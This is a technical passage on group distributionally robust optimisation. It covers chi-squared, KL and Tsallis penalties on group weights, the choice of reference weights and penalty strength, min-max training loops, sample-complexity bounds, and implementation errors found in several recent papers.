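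The formula fails when 2μ is smaller than the gap between L̄ and the lowest group loss, because it then gives a negative weight. In the example, the limit is μ = 0.017. Below the limit, the groups with the lowest losses get no weight and the others get r_k(L_k − η)/(2μ), with the threshold η chosen to make the weights sum to one. Levy and colleagues derive this form for individual examples, with a penalty strength that corresponds to 2μ here.

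The second standard penalty uses the KL divergence, Σ_k λ_k log(λ_k/r_k), with a strength ν. The same argument now gives

λ_k = r_k · exp(L_k/ν) / Σ_j r_j · exp(L_j/ν), and V = ν · log Σ_k r_k · exp(L_k/ν).

The expression for V is a soft maximum that lies between the average loss and the largest group loss. It approaches the average as ν grows and the largest loss as ν shrinks. Every group with a positive reference weight keeps a positive weight. With equal reference weights and ν = 0.5, the exponentials for the three losses are 1.49, 2.72 and 6.05. Dividing by their sum gives weights of 0.145, 0.265 and 0.590, with a skewness of about 36 and only 281 effective examples.

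For small differences in loss, the KL divergence is about half the chi-squared divergence, so ν = 2μ gives nearly the same weights. The weights diverge when the differences are large compared with ν, because they depend linearly on the losses under the chi-squared penalty and exponentially under the KL penalty. With ν = 0.1 to match μ = 0.05, and both divergences measured from the sample proportions, the KL weights are 0.066, 0.132 and 0.802. Their skewness is 65, compared with 2.2 under the chi-squared penalty.

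The two penalties also differ in how heavily they penalise extreme mixtures. Putting all the weight on group k gives a penalty of μ(1/r_k − 1) under chi-squared and ν log(1/r_k) under KL, which for the judgments is 99μ and only 4.6ν. The chi-squared penalty matches the guarantee better, because the skewness in the bound is one plus the chi-squared divergence. The KL penalty is easier to use in an algorithm that multiplies weights by exponentials, which is probably why most of the recent papers on neural networks use it.

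### The reference weights

The same penalty at the same strength can produce very different weights, depending on where it measures from:

| Penalty | Reference weights | Web, articles, judgments | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared, μ = 0.05 | Sample proportions | 0.594, 0.329, 0.077 | 2.2 |
| Chi-squared, μ = 0.05 | Equal | 0, 0, 1 | 100 |
| KL, ν = 0.5 | Sample proportions | 0.815, 0.148, 0.037 | 1.1 |
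| KL, ν = 0.5 | Equal | 0.145, 0.265, 0.590 | 36 |
| KL, ν = 0.1 | Sample proportions | 0.066, 0.132, 0.802 | 65 |

Changing the reference raises the KL skewness from 1.1 to 36, and making the penalty five times weaker raises it from 1.1 to 65, so the choice of reference matters as much as the strength. A stronger penalty cannot make up for a bad reference, because an infinitely strong penalty forces the weights to equal the reference. With equal weights as the reference, the skewness is 12.5 in this example, and with the sample proportions, the result is ERM.

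To keep a generalisation bound meaningful, the reference should be the sample proportions, because the bound measures skewness relative to them. Equal weights are a reasonable reference if the groups are of similar size, or if the designer would be content with equal weights and the smallest group has enough data to support them. If one group is tiny, an equal reference loses most of the effective sample size even before the opponent changes the weights.

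Changing what the weights multiply is a mistake that is harder to see. *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (Feoktistov, Ignashin and colleagues, 2025) presents ALSO, an optimiser that penalises the group weights' KL divergence from a chosen reference inside the maximum. Its objective multiplies each group weight by the *sum* of the group's losses, scaled so that equal weights reproduce ERM exactly. This is convenient because a penalty towards equal weights then pulls towards ordinary training.

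However, the opponent now compares the groups' total losses. In the three-group example, the scaled totals are 0.54 for the web pages, 0.135 for the articles and 0.027 for the judgments, so the opponent favours the web pages, which are the easiest group. With ν = 0.5, the judgments' share of the training objective falls from 1% to 0.4%. This is not a problem if the groups are equal in size. Otherwise, one should give the opponent average losses and set the reference to the sample proportions, which also gives ERM in the limit.

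### A penalty or a limit

For a given model, every penalty corresponds to a limit on the divergence. The penalised weights in the example have a chi-squared divergence of 1.18 from the sample proportions, and they are also the worst case in a ball of radius 1.18. (If some other λ in the ball had a higher loss, it would also have a higher penalised value.) In the other direction, Levy and colleagues use the fact that the worst case in a ball of radius ρ equals

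min_{μ ≥ 0} { V_μ(θ) + μρ },

where V_μ is the penalised value at strength μ. In the example, 0.293 + 0.05 × 1.18 = 0.352, which is the loss at the opponent's best weights.

The equivalence holds only for a fixed model, and training changes the model. Under the penalty, the divergence of the chosen weights is Var/(4μ²). If training shrinks all the loss gaps tenfold, the divergence falls a hundredfold to 0.012 and the weights return almost to the sample proportions. The ball's weights stay at 0.594, 0.329 and 0.077 however small the gaps become. A ball therefore protects against the same set of mixtures throughout training, but it also assigns the same weights when a gap is 0.03, which may be noise, as when it is 0.3.

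Which behaviour works better is an empirical question, and one recent result favours the ball. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, train language models to resist prompts designed to extract harmful answers, and reweight the training examples by their loss. They combine a KL ball of radius ε with a KL penalty of strength κ, and show that the two together reduce to a single soft maximum:

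min_{β ≥ 0} { βε + (β + κ) · log (average of exp(loss/(β + κ))) }.

In the notation above, ν = β + κ. The penalty keeps ν at or above κ, and β is positive only when ν = κ would let the weights leave the ball. Zhang and colleagues either learn β during training or recompute it at every step. They report that a fixed β performed substantially worse, and they think this is because a fixed value cannot adapt to each batch. On one 7-billion-parameter model, the average attack success rate was 22.6% with uniform weights and 12.1% with β recomputed at every step. Their tests use 40 harmful requests and the opponent reweights single examples, so the result may not carry over to a few large groups, whose average losses are much less noisy.

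A penalty also combines well with a cap on the weights. Levy and colleagues analyse conditional value at risk with an added KL penalty, in which each weight is the smaller of r_k · exp((L_k − η)/ν) and the cap r_k/α. The penalty smooths the sharp cut-off that makes the plain cap awkward, and lowers the objective by at most ν · log(1/α). In the example, a cap of five times the sample proportions changes the KL weights at ν = 0.1 from 0.066, 0.132 and 0.802 to 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, and reduces the skewness from 65 to 2.8. This seems the safest option so far for someone who wants KL updates and a usable bound.

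### Choosing the strength

For the chi-squared penalty measured from the sample proportions, lowering μ takes the example from ERM to the worst group:

| μ | Web, articles, judgments | Skewness | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869, 0.114, 0.017 | 1.01 | 9,883 |
| 0.05 | 0.594, 0.329, 0.077 | 2.2 | 4,578 |
| 0.01 | 0, 0.720, 0.280 | 13.6 | 735 |
| 0.002 | 0, 0, 1 | 100 | 100 |

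At μ = 0.01 the web pages, which are 90% of the data, get zero weight. At μ = 0.002 the objective equals the worst group's loss, and weakening the penalty further changes nothing. With a KL penalty, the weights approach this limit but never reach it.

These values are in units of loss, so a μ that suits one data set or one stage of training need not suit another. A more portable way to think about the strength is to name a skewness s that one can afford and solve for μ:

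μ = (standard deviation of the group losses) / (2√(s − 1)),

provided that no weight comes out negative. In the example the standard deviation is 0.109, so keeping half of the effective sample size (s = 2) requires μ = 0.054. Recomputing μ at every step would turn the penalty back into a ball.

This gives a starting point, which then has to be refined by validation. Levy and colleagues point out that we rarely know the right radius in advance, so tuning the penalty directly on held-out data often makes sense. They tuned their own objectives, which reweight individual examples, to help the hardest subpopulation. On handwritten digits mixed with a few typed ones, DRO lowered the loss on the worst subgroup by 17.5% to 27% compared with ERM. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the loss on the ten worst classes fell by 5% to 10%, but the average loss rose by up to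 10%.

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, give a reason to start with little robustness and increase it gradually. They show that, for concave rewards (equivalent to convex losses), a little robustness greatly reduces the variance of the reward on new data, while its effect on the mean reward is almost an order of magnitude smaller. They propose using resampled data to plot the mean against the variance for each strength of robustness, then choosing a point on that curve. In their examples, fixing the strength in advance, such as at a 90% confidence level, can give very conservative solutions.

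The curve does not settle how much average loss to accept for lower variance. *Decision Making under the Exponential Family* (2024) illustrates the options on a stock-ordering problem with 100 past observations. It splits the data into folds, solves the problem on some of them at each radius and measures the cost on the others. One can then pick the radius with the lowest average cost, the lowest variance, or the lowest mean of the average cost and its standard deviation. For group weights, the natural equivalents are the average validation loss, the worst group's validation loss, or a mixture of the two. Selecting on the average alone will often lead back to ERM, unless reweighting helps every group.

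Choosing the penalty strength by accuracy on the worst group is unreliable because that group is often the smallest. If we set aside 20 of the 100 court judgments for validation, the measured accuracy on them can have a standard error of 11 percentage points. Rotating the folds so that every judgment is used once for validation reduces this to about 5 points, which is still larger than many of the gains reported in the literature. If we compare ten strengths on such a group and keep the best, it may have won by chance, as in the coin-guessing contest. It is better to try a few widely spaced values and to prefer the stronger penalty when the results are close.

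### A penalty that changes nothing

The penalty applies to the opponent, which chooses the group weights, so the rule that updates those weights must include it. It is easy to leave the penalty out of this rule when writing the program.

Johnny, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification*, appear to have done this. They classify chest scans, with groups defined by hospital in one task and by sex and diagnosis in another. At each step they multiply every group weight by exp(0.01 × the group's loss) and renormalise. The model then minimises

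Σ_k λ_k L_k(θ) + α · KL(λ, equal weights),

where they describe α as controlling how strongly the weights stay near equality. But α does not occur in the weight update. It occurs only in the model's loss, where the KL term depends on the weights and not on θ. They also state that they detach the group losses in the weight update from the computation of gradients, so no gradient reaches θ through the weights. The derivative of the KL term with respect to θ is therefore zero, and as written every value of α gives the same training steps. The sign is wrong as well. If the opponent did maximise this expression, the added term would reward concentrated weights.

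Johnny and colleagues nevertheless report different results for different α. On the hospital task, the score is 0.817 without the penalty and 0.824, 0.726 and 0.835 for α of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. They attribute the drop at 0.3 to the penalty over-constraining the weights, but then the stronger penalty at 0.5 would have to do at least as much harm. On the second task, the score for women with squamous cell carcinoma, a group with only five training scans, moves from 0.53 to 0.33, 0.38, 0.64 and 0.32 as α rises from 0 to 1. If the equations match the program, the most likely cause is random variation between runs. A KL term in the validation loss could also have changed when training stopped, because they use that loss for early stopping. Alternatively, the program may differ from the equations. In either case, the scores are not good evidence that α = 0.5 is a robust setting.

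Their claim that a large α recovers ERM would also need correcting in a working version. A strong penalty towards equal weights weights the groups equally, which is very different from ERM when one group has five scans and another has 125.

The repair is to subtract the penalty inside the maximum and differentiate it with respect to the weights. For KL, a step of size s becomes

log λ_k ← log λ_k + s · [L_k − ν · log(λ_k/r_k)],

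followed by renormalisation. The weights stop moving when the bracket is the same for every group, which is the closed-form solution above. For chi-squared, the penalty contributes −2μλ_k/r_k to the derivative, plus a constant that renormalising removes. (Mohri and colleagues print this term with the symbol that they use elsewhere for the penalty on the model's size.)

Feoktistov and colleagues include the penalty in their weight update, but their listing of ALSO seems to contain a different error. It subtracts the group losses, whereas their simpler algorithm a few pages earlier in effect adds them. Implementing the listing as printed would lower the weights of the groups with the highest losses.

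A short test catches all of these errors. It holds the losses at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, starts from equal weights and runs only the weight update. With a KL penalty towards equal weights and ν = 0.5, the weights should settle at about 0.145, 0.265 and 0.590. If the penalty has no effect and the step size is 0.01, they reach 0.001, 0.018 and 0.981 after 1,000 updates and continue to concentrate on the group with the highest loss.

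The published numbers in *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ for Speech Representation Learning* (Khan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) pass this test. The speech model learns to predict labels that a random table, called a codebook, assigns to short stretches of sound. Each of four codebooks is a group, and all four groups use the same recordings. The KL penalty towards equal weights is inside the maximum, and the weight update includes the penalty's derivative. At one training step the four losses are 3.406, 3.479, 3.415 and 3.580, and the weights are 0.234, 0.252, 0.236 and 0.278, exactly as the closed form gives for ν = 1. In a separate run without the penalty, one codebook has all the weight, although its loss is only 0.04 above the next highest.

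The average word error rate across five languages follows the path one would expect from a working penalty:

| Weighting of the four codebooks | Average word error rate (%) |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 9.1 |
| ν = 0.5 | 8.6 |
| ν = 1.0 | 8.4 |
| ν = 1.5 | 8.6 |
| Equal weights | 8.9 |

The worst-group limit does slightly worse than equal weights, and intermediate penalty strengths do better than either. Much of the gain comes from Portuguese, the language with the least data, where the error rate falls from 18.9% to 17.7%. The differences are small, and Khan and colleagues compare the strengths on the test sets, so the result for the best strength is somewhat optimistic. Weights so close to equal also make a surprisingly large difference. Equal reference weights are natural here because every codebook has the same number of examples and no mixture of them reduces the effective sample size.

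### Tsallis penalties and STaR-DRO

KL and chi-squared towards equal weights belong to one family. The Tsallis penalty of order q charges the opponent

τ · Σ_k λ_k^q / (q(q − 1)),

where τ is the strength. As q approaches 1, this behaves like the KL penalty with ν = τ. At q = 2 it is a chi-squared penalty with μ = τ/(2K). For the three losses and τ = 0.5, the weights are 0.145, 0.265 and 0.590 in the KL limit, 0.028, 0.219 and 0.753 at q = 1.5, and 0, 0.1 and 0.9 at q = 2. A higher order makes the opponent more willing to drop the easiest groups entirely.

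Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026), in *STaR-DRO*, use the Tsallis form to fine-tune language models that label messages between patients and clinicians. They object that the usual exponential update always leaves some weight on every group, including groups the model has already learned. Their rule works as follows:

1. Estimate each group's loss from the current batch and smooth it with a running average over earlier batches.
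2. Divide the smoothed losses by their weighted mean, so that only relative difficulty counts. A group that is missing from the batch gets a signal of zero.
3. Raise each group weight to the power q − 1, with q slightly above 1 (at most 1.3), and add a small multiple of the group's signal.
4. Subtract a common threshold, set negative results to zero, and raise the rest to the power 1/(q − 1). The threshold is the number that makes the new weights sum to one.
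5. Convert the weights into multipliers for the loss. A group at or below the equal weight 1/K gets a multiplier of 1, and one above it gets a multiplier between 1 and a ceiling U, which they set between 10 and 30.

The Tsallis term in steps 3 and 4 measures the distance from the *previous* weights, and the rule uses no fixed reference after the first step. The term therefore limits how fast the weights move but not how far. If the relative losses stayed constant and every group appeared in every batch, the weights would drift until the hardest group had all the weight. It would be misleading to call the term a penalty in this section's sense, because no graded guarantee follows from it.

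Step 5 does more to protect the guarantee. Suppose the rule gives weights of 0.145, 0.265 and 0.590 in the three-group example, with U = 10 and the curvature setting that Fodeh and colleagues use. Each court judgment then counts 5.4 times as much as any other example, so the judgments make up about 5% of the training objective instead of 59%, and the skewness is 1.2. More generally, the multipliers act like the earlier cap on group weights, with κ = U. However, the model no longer minimises the loss that the opponent maximises, so the min-max theory no longer describes the result.

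The zero signal for absent groups also puts rare groups at a disadvantage. A group that appears in one batch in twenty has its weight pushed up only in those batches, so its weight can fall even if its loss is the highest. The smoothing in step 1 does not help, because the rule does not use a missing group's smoothed loss. The method of Johnny and colleagues has the same problem, because it also counts an absent group's loss as zero. With random batches of eight scans, their group of five women would appear in about 5% of batches and the group of 125 in about 78%. The smaller group would need a loss about 15 times as high for its weight to grow as fast.

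Fodeh and colleagues report that STaR-DRO improved the average F1 score for labels by 1.1 points over ordinary fine-tuning and by 2.2 points over standard group DRO. It also reduced validation loss within groups by 21% and 15% against the same two baselines. Standard group DRO made the three smaller of their four Llama models worse than ordinary fine-tuning. STaR-DRO changes the smoothing, the rescaling, the Tsallis step and the multipliers together, so these results do not isolate the benefit of the Tsallis step. The bounded multipliers alone might account for much of the difference, because they keep the training weights close to the sample proportions.

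## Solving the min-max problem

The formulas for the penalised weights take the group losses as given. In training, the losses change with every model step, and each batch gives only a noisy estimate of them. An algorithm therefore has to update the model and the group weights together and still end up near the min-max solution.

### The standard loop

Sagawa and colleagues introduced the loop that most later methods modify. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization*, analyse a version that starts from equal weights and repeats three steps for T rounds:

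1. Draw one example from each group and compute its loss ℓ_k under the current model.
2. Move θ a small step against the gradient of Σ_k λ_k ℓ_k.
3. Multiply each λ_k by exp(η·ℓ_k), where η is a step size, and divide by the total so that the weights again sum to one. This is the exponentiated-gradient update.

The output is the average of the T models along the way, not the last one.

In the two-source example, the pooled model (p = 1/4) has expected losses of 0.29 on source A and 0.84 on source B, the coin. With η = 0.5, one update changes the weights on A and B from 0.5 each to 0.43 and 0.57. The best prediction for the new mixture is p = 0.28, and further rounds move p towards 1/2.

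Sagawa and colleagues found that an older algorithm, which picked the group with the highest average loss at each iteration, was unstable in some settings. Their runs with the gradual update took less than 5% longer than runs with ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

### Why the averaged model is near-optimal

Write h(θ, λ) for Σ_k λ_k L_k(θ), and let θ_t and λ_t be the model and weights in round t. The learner's shortfall is how much more loss it had than the best single model would have had against the same weights:

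S_θ = Σ_t h(θ_t, λ_t) − min_θ Σ_t h(θ, λ_t).

The opponent's shortfall is how much more loss the best fixed weights would have produced against the same models:

S_λ = max_λ Σ_t h(θ_t, λ) − Σ_t h(θ_t, λ_t).

(Online-learning researchers call both quantities regret, which is not the regret that Agarwal and Zhang minimise.) When we add the two, the middle terms cancel. Let θ̄ and λ̄ be the averages over the T rounds. Because h is convex in θ, h(θ̄, λ) is at most the average of the h(θ_t, λ). Because h is linear in λ, the average of the h(θ, λ_t) is exactly h(θ, λ̄). Dividing by T therefore gives

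max_λ h(θ̄, λ) − min_θ h(θ, λ̄) ≤ (S_θ + S_λ)/T.

The subtracted term is at most the min-max value, since the opponent can do at least as well as by playing λ̄. So the worst-group loss of θ̄ exceeds the lowest possible worst-group loss by at most (S_θ + S_λ)/T. Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022) base their analysis on this inequality in *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*.

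It remains to show that the shortfalls grow more slowly than T. For the opponent, suppose the losses lie between 0 and 1 and the updates use the exact group losses. Let Z_t be the sum over groups of exp(η × the group's total loss so far), so that Z_0 = K. Round t multiplies Z by Σ_k λ_k exp(ηL_k), which is at most exp(η·h(θ_t, λ_t) + η²/8) by Hoeffding's lemma. At the end, Z_T is at least exp(η × the largest total loss of any group). Taking logarithms, we get

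S_λ ≤ (log K)/η + ηT/8.

The best step size is η = √(8·log K/T), which makes S_λ/T at most √(log K/(2T)). With three groups and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 0.007. Gradient descent on a convex loss also has a shortfall of order √T, so the total error shrinks like 1/√T, and halving it takes four times as many rounds.

The averaging step requires convexity. The average of two good neural networks can be a bad network, and practitioners usually keep the last model or the best one on validation data, so the proof does not cover the models they deploy.

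### Why the last model can be worse

Take the earlier example of two groups with losses θ and 1 − θ, whose robust solution is θ = 1/2 with equal weights. While group 1 has more than half the weight, the learner lowers θ. The weights return to equality only after θ has fallen below 1/2 for some time, by which point group 2 has the higher loss and is gaining weight. The model and the weights therefore chase each other in a cycle. With both step sizes at 0.1 and small swings, one cycle takes about 63 rounds, and its width depends on the order of the updates:

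| Update rule | Width after one cycle |
|---|---|
| Model and weights move at the same time | 37% wider |
| Weights respond to the model's new position | unchanged |
| The same, with extrapolated weights in the model step | 27% narrower |

With extrapolation, the model step uses λ_t + (λ_t − λ_{t−1}), the next value of the weights if they repeat their last change. The learner therefore adjusts to a change in the weights before it is complete, which damps the cycle. Averaging instead removes the cycle from the output, since the average of θ over a full cycle is 1/2.

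### How many examples the loop needs

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues prove that, with one example per group in each round, the error is of order √(log K/T) with high probability. Reaching an error of ε takes about K·log K/ε² examples in total. Soma and colleagues prove a lower bound of order K/ε² for any algorithm, so the simple loop is within a factor of log K of the best possible. The lower bound is plausible because any group could be the one whose loss is slightly too high, and detecting a difference of ε in an average takes about 1/ε² examples.

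The constants in these rates are large. The theorem's constant depends on D, which measures the size of the set of models, and on G, the largest gradient. With three groups, DG = 1 and 95% confidence, the theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.1 only after about 500,000 rounds.

Drawing from every group in every round is inconvenient when there are many groups, so Sagawa and colleagues pick one group uniformly at random each round. Multiplying the loss and gradient estimates by K keeps them right on average, but the extra noise raises the number of examples needed for the guarantee to K²·log K/ε².

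Soma and colleagues avoid this by drawing the group from the current weights λ, so the model step needs no correction. In the weight update, they divide the loss by λ_k because group k is drawn with probability λ_k. This update is a bandit problem, a well-studied setting in which only the loss of the chosen option is observed. By using a Tsallis term of order 1/2 there instead of KL, they obtain K/ε² with no logarithm.

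Zhang, Zhao and colleagues object that this analysis compares the result with a model and weights fixed in advance, although the worst-case weights depend on the outcome of the run. They use a different bandit algorithm that allows for this dependence, and recover the K·log K/ε² bound on the number of examples while drawing one example per round.

All these counts assume that we can draw as many examples as we like from each group. If one group has only 100 examples, the basic loop must stop after 100 rounds, however many examples the others have. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues therefore draw larger batches from larger groups and multiply each group's loss by a fixed scale factor. Up to logarithms and constants, the excess loss on group k is then 1/m_min + 1/√m_k, where m_min is the size of the smallest group. For the 9,000 web pages, 900 articles and 100 court judgments, this gives 0.02, 0.04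 and 0.11, compared with 0.1 for every group under the basic loop. However, the scale factors change the min-max problem, so the excess is measured relative to the solution of the rescaled problem.

If the loop draws repeatedly from a fixed training set, ε measures the distance from the lowest worst-group *training* loss, and the generalisation bound must be added to ε.

### Drawing more from the hard groups

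In the counts above, one group needs only 1/ε² examples because the bounds D and G limit how much there is to learn. For a general class of classifiers with VC dimension d, one group needs about d/ε² examples. Sampling all K groups equally then takes about dK/ε² examples in total, as if each group were a separate problem. Research on multi-distribution learning studies how much a learner can reduce this total by choosing during training which groups to sample next.

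*Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm that needs about (d + K)/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors, which matches the best known lower bound. This can reduce the number of examples by nearly a factor of K. With d = 1,000, 20 groups and ε = 0.05, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the algorithm needs about 400,000 examples instead of 8 million. Roughly, the groups share one sample of size d/ε² for learning, and each group needs only about 1/ε² more examples to check whether the model does well on it.

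The saving depends on the algorithm returning a randomised predictor of the kind described earlier. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues prove that if the output must be a single model from the class, some problems require on the order of dK/ε² examples, so in those cases adaptive sampling saves almost nothing.

Adaptive sampling also takes time, because each round of collection has to wait for the previous round's results. Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025) analyse the number of rounds in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*. For 100 groups, their lower-bound construction has one group that takes d examples to learn, ten that take d/10 and 89 that take d/100, and the learner does not know which groups are which.

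| Rounds of collection | Strategy | Total examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | d from every group | 100d |
| 2 | d/10 from every group, then d from the one that is still unlearned | 11d |
| 3 | d/100 from every group, d/10 from the 11 still unlearned, then d from the last | about 3d |

Skipping the intermediate round would take more examples, because with only a few the learner cannot tell the hardest group from the ten of medium difficulty. More generally, if some model makes no errors on any group, learning in r rounds takes roughly d·K^(2/r)/ε + K/ε examples, and about log K rounds are enough to get the full saving. When no model is perfect, Haghtalab and colleagues need (d + K)/ε² examples and about √K rounds. Their algorithm for the error-free case also uses an exponential update, raising a group's weight by a fixed factor when its error is above a threshold and lowering it otherwise.

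This theory assumes that fresh examples are available on demand, so it no longer applies once the court judgments have run out.

### The step size as a fading penalty

The exponentiated-gradient update contains a penalty of its own. Suppose the group losses stay constant. Starting from equal weights, T updates of size η give

λ_k = exp(ηT·L_k) / Σ_j exp(ηT·L_j).

These weights exactly solve the KL-penalised problem with equal reference weights and ν = 1/(ηT). With η = 0.01, 200 updates give the same weights as a penalty of ν = 0.5, and 1,000 updates the same as ν = 0.1. The penalty weakens in proportion to 1/T but never reaches zero.

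If the losses change during training, the identity still holds with each L_k replaced by the group's average loss over the T rounds. If the step size changes, ν is one over the sum of the step sizes. *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses steps that shrink over time so that T need not be chosen in advance, and the implied penalty then fades more slowly.

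With the step size that minimises the bound on S_λ, the implied ν after 10,000 rounds with three groups is 0.003, so the loop effectively solves the unpenalised problem. In a short run with a small step, by contrast, the weights stay near their starting values even if the objective has no penalty, and training for longer changes the mixture as well as the model.

### A fixed reference or the previous weights

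The identity follows from the fact that each update solves a small penalised problem. The new weights maximise

Σ_k λ_k ℓ_k − (1/η)·KL(λ, λ_t),

where λ_t are the weights from the previous round. Like the Tsallis term in STaR-DRO, this penalty limits how fast the weights move but not how far. A penalty towards fixed reference weights r does limit the distance. An algorithm can use both at once, and the update then becomes

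λ_{t+1,k} ∝ [λ_{t,k} · r_k^(ην) · exp(η·ℓ_k)]^(1/(1+ην)).

The exponent 1/(1 + ην) gives older losses less influence on the weights. With η = 0.01 and ν = 0.5, the weights depend mainly on losses from about the last 200 rounds. Without the fixed reference (ν = 0), the loss from the first round counts as much as the latest one.

This matters when a group's difficulty changes during training. Suppose two groups have losses of 0.2 and 0.9 for 10,000 rounds and then swap. With ν = 0 and η = 0.01, the first group's weight has fallen by a factor of e^70 relative to the second's by the time of the swap, and it takes another 10,000 rounds to catch up. With ν = 0.5, the ratio of the weights never exceeds about 4, and the first group catches up in about 140 rounds.

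The weight update in ALSO, the optimiser of Feoktistov and colleagues, has this combined form, apart from the apparent sign error. It also extrapolates, but it applies this to the loss estimates and gradients instead of the weights. For a simpler version with convex, smooth losses, exact gradients and penalties on both the weights and the parameters, they prove that the squared distance to the solution shrinks by a constant factor in every round. Reaching accuracy ε then takes on the order of log(1/ε) rounds, compared with 1/ε² for the standard loop. A penalty towards a fixed reference can therefore make the problem easier to solve, as well as limiting how skewed the weights become.

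### A guarantee for one non-convex neuron

For general non-convex losses, existing theory guarantees only a point where the objective is flat, which may be far from the best model. Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, prove more for the smallest neural network there is, a single neuron. It predicts σ(θ·x), where x is a list of d numbers and σ is a function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Their objective is

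min_θ max_λ { Σ_k λ_k · E_k[(σ(θ·x) − y)²] − ν · D(λ, equal weights) },

where E_k is the average over group k and D is the KL or chi-squared divergence. The labels y may be wrong in any way at all, including ways chosen to mislead the learner. With such labels, even for one group with normally distributed inputs, no polynomial-time algorithm is expected to get within an additive ε of the best neuron. Cao and colleagues therefore aim for a loss within a constant factor of the best.

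The inputs of every group must satisfy two assumptions. Large values must be exponentially rare in every direction, and the inputs that clearly activate a neuron must still vary in every direction. Normal distributions satisfy both. A group in which one input coordinate is always zero violates the second, so its data contain no information about the corresponding parameter.

The assumptions imply a property called sharpness. For the robust solution θ* and some constant c > 0, every group satisfies

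E_k[(σ(θ·x) − σ(θ*·x)) · (θ·x − θ*·x)] ≥ c·‖θ − θ*‖².

In words, a neuron whose parameters are far from θ* must make clearly different predictions from θ*. This condition replaces convexity in the proof because it rules out distant neurons that behave like θ* on the data.

Each iteration of the algorithm has three parts:

1. Extrapolate the weights from their last two values, as in the cycle example but with a factor that depends on the step sizes. The result can contain negative numbers, which complicates the proof.
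2. Move θ using these weights and a simplified gradient, in which the largest slope of σ replaces its actual slope.
3. Choose new weights by maximising the penalised loss minus a second penalty for distance from the previous weights.

Extrapolating the weights requires storing only K extra numbers. An earlier method for single neurons extrapolated the model, which requires storing old copies of all its parameters. Cao and colleagues also tried the weight update in a small language-model training run.

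Let OPT be the loss of θ* on its worst group. Cao and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the output θ̂ satisfies ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ C·(OPT + ε) for a constant C. Since the two neurons are close, their predictions are close in every group, so the worst-group loss of θ̂ is also at most a constant times OPT + ε. With all five parameters that describe the activation function and the input distribution set to 1, the paper's formulas give a constant of about a trillion, though the authors say they did not try to optimise it. The theorem is informative if some neuron fits every group almost perfectly, so that OPT is close to zero.

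The number of examples is of order Kd/ε², split equally between the groups. The number of iterations is of order

min{ log(1/ε)/√ν, √K/ε }.

With K = 7, ε = 0.01 and constants ignored, this comes to about 15 iterations for ν = 0.1, 46 for ν = 0.01 and 265 for ν = 0. The penalty no longer reduces the number of iterations once ν is below about 0.0003.

The theorem thus holds with ν = 0, so the penalty speeds up the algorithm but is not needed for the guarantee. The algorithm still needs the penalty towards the previous weights, which has a small positive strength even when ν = 0. A larger ν lets the algorithm reach its target in fewer iterations but makes the target less robust. Both θ* and OPT depend on ν, and when ν is large, θ* is close to the best neuron for equal weights, whose worst-group loss may be much higher than the lowest possible.

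### Two reasons to penalise

The statistical reason for a penalty was that a small sample cannot support very skewed weights. It applies only when the reference is the sample proportions, and it weakens as data accumulate. The computational reason is that the penalty gives the maximisation over group weights a single solution, which changes smoothly with the losses. This holds at any sample size and for any reference that gives every group some weight.

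In the neuron theorem, the statistical and optimisation reasons for the penalty favour the same reference weights, because the groups are the same size and equal weights therefore match the sample proportions. When group sizes differ, a penalty towards equal weights may speed up the optimisation but lose most of the effective sample size. It therefore seems best to choose the reference weights on statistical grounds and treat any gain in speed as a bonus.

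Levy and colleagues found another computational advantage of the penalty over the ball when the opponent reweights single examples. The worst-case loss within a batch of n examples underestimates the worst-case loss over the whole data set, because a small batch rarely contains the most extreme examples. This bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/n with a chi-squared penalty, but their bound for a chi-squared ball shrinks only like 1/√n, up to a logarithmic factor. To reach an error of ε, their method needs on the order of 1/ε² gradient evaluations with the penalty and 1/ε³ with the ball.

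### Signs that the loop is failing

When a group's weight swings regularly and peaks after its loss does, training is in the cycle described above. A smaller step size for the weights, extrapolation, or a penalty that pulls the weights towards fixed values reduces the swings. If the last model is deployed instead of an average of the iterates, its quality depends on where in the cycle training stopped.

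**Collapse on one group.** Putting all the weight on one group can be correct, as in the coin example. A useful check is whether that group's loss on held-out data is still falling. If it isn't, the loss may be mostly noise, and subtracting a reference loss is the better fix. Zhang, Bai and colleagues consider a single outlier group that dominates the maximum, and cap each weight at 1/k. The cap makes the problem less extreme and slightly reduces the number of examples needed, from K·log K/ε² to K·log(K/k)/ε². Collapse can also happen because the code leaves the penalty out of the weight update.

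**Noisy estimates for small groups.** If a batch contains two court judgments and the loss has a standard deviation of 1, the estimated group loss has a standard error of 0.7, which is larger than most of the gaps between groups in the running example. The exponentiated-gradient update averages this noise over many rounds if η is small. Recomputing the closed-form weights from each batch does not average it, so with ν = 0.1, overestimating a group's loss by 0.7 multiplies its weight by about 1,100 before renormalising.

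Dividing by a small sampling probability causes similar jumps. If the loop samples groups according to λ and draws a group with a weight of 0.01 and a loss of 0.9, the corrected estimate is 90, and one update with η = 0.01 multiplies the group's weight by about 2.5. The bandit algorithm of Zhang, Zhao and colleagues uses one minus the loss, so a draw can only lower its group's weight before renormalising. The algorithm also adds a small constant to the probability in the denominator. Stratified sampling is simpler where the data allow it, because every group contributes equally to every batch and no correction is needed.

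## When a large network fits its training data anyway

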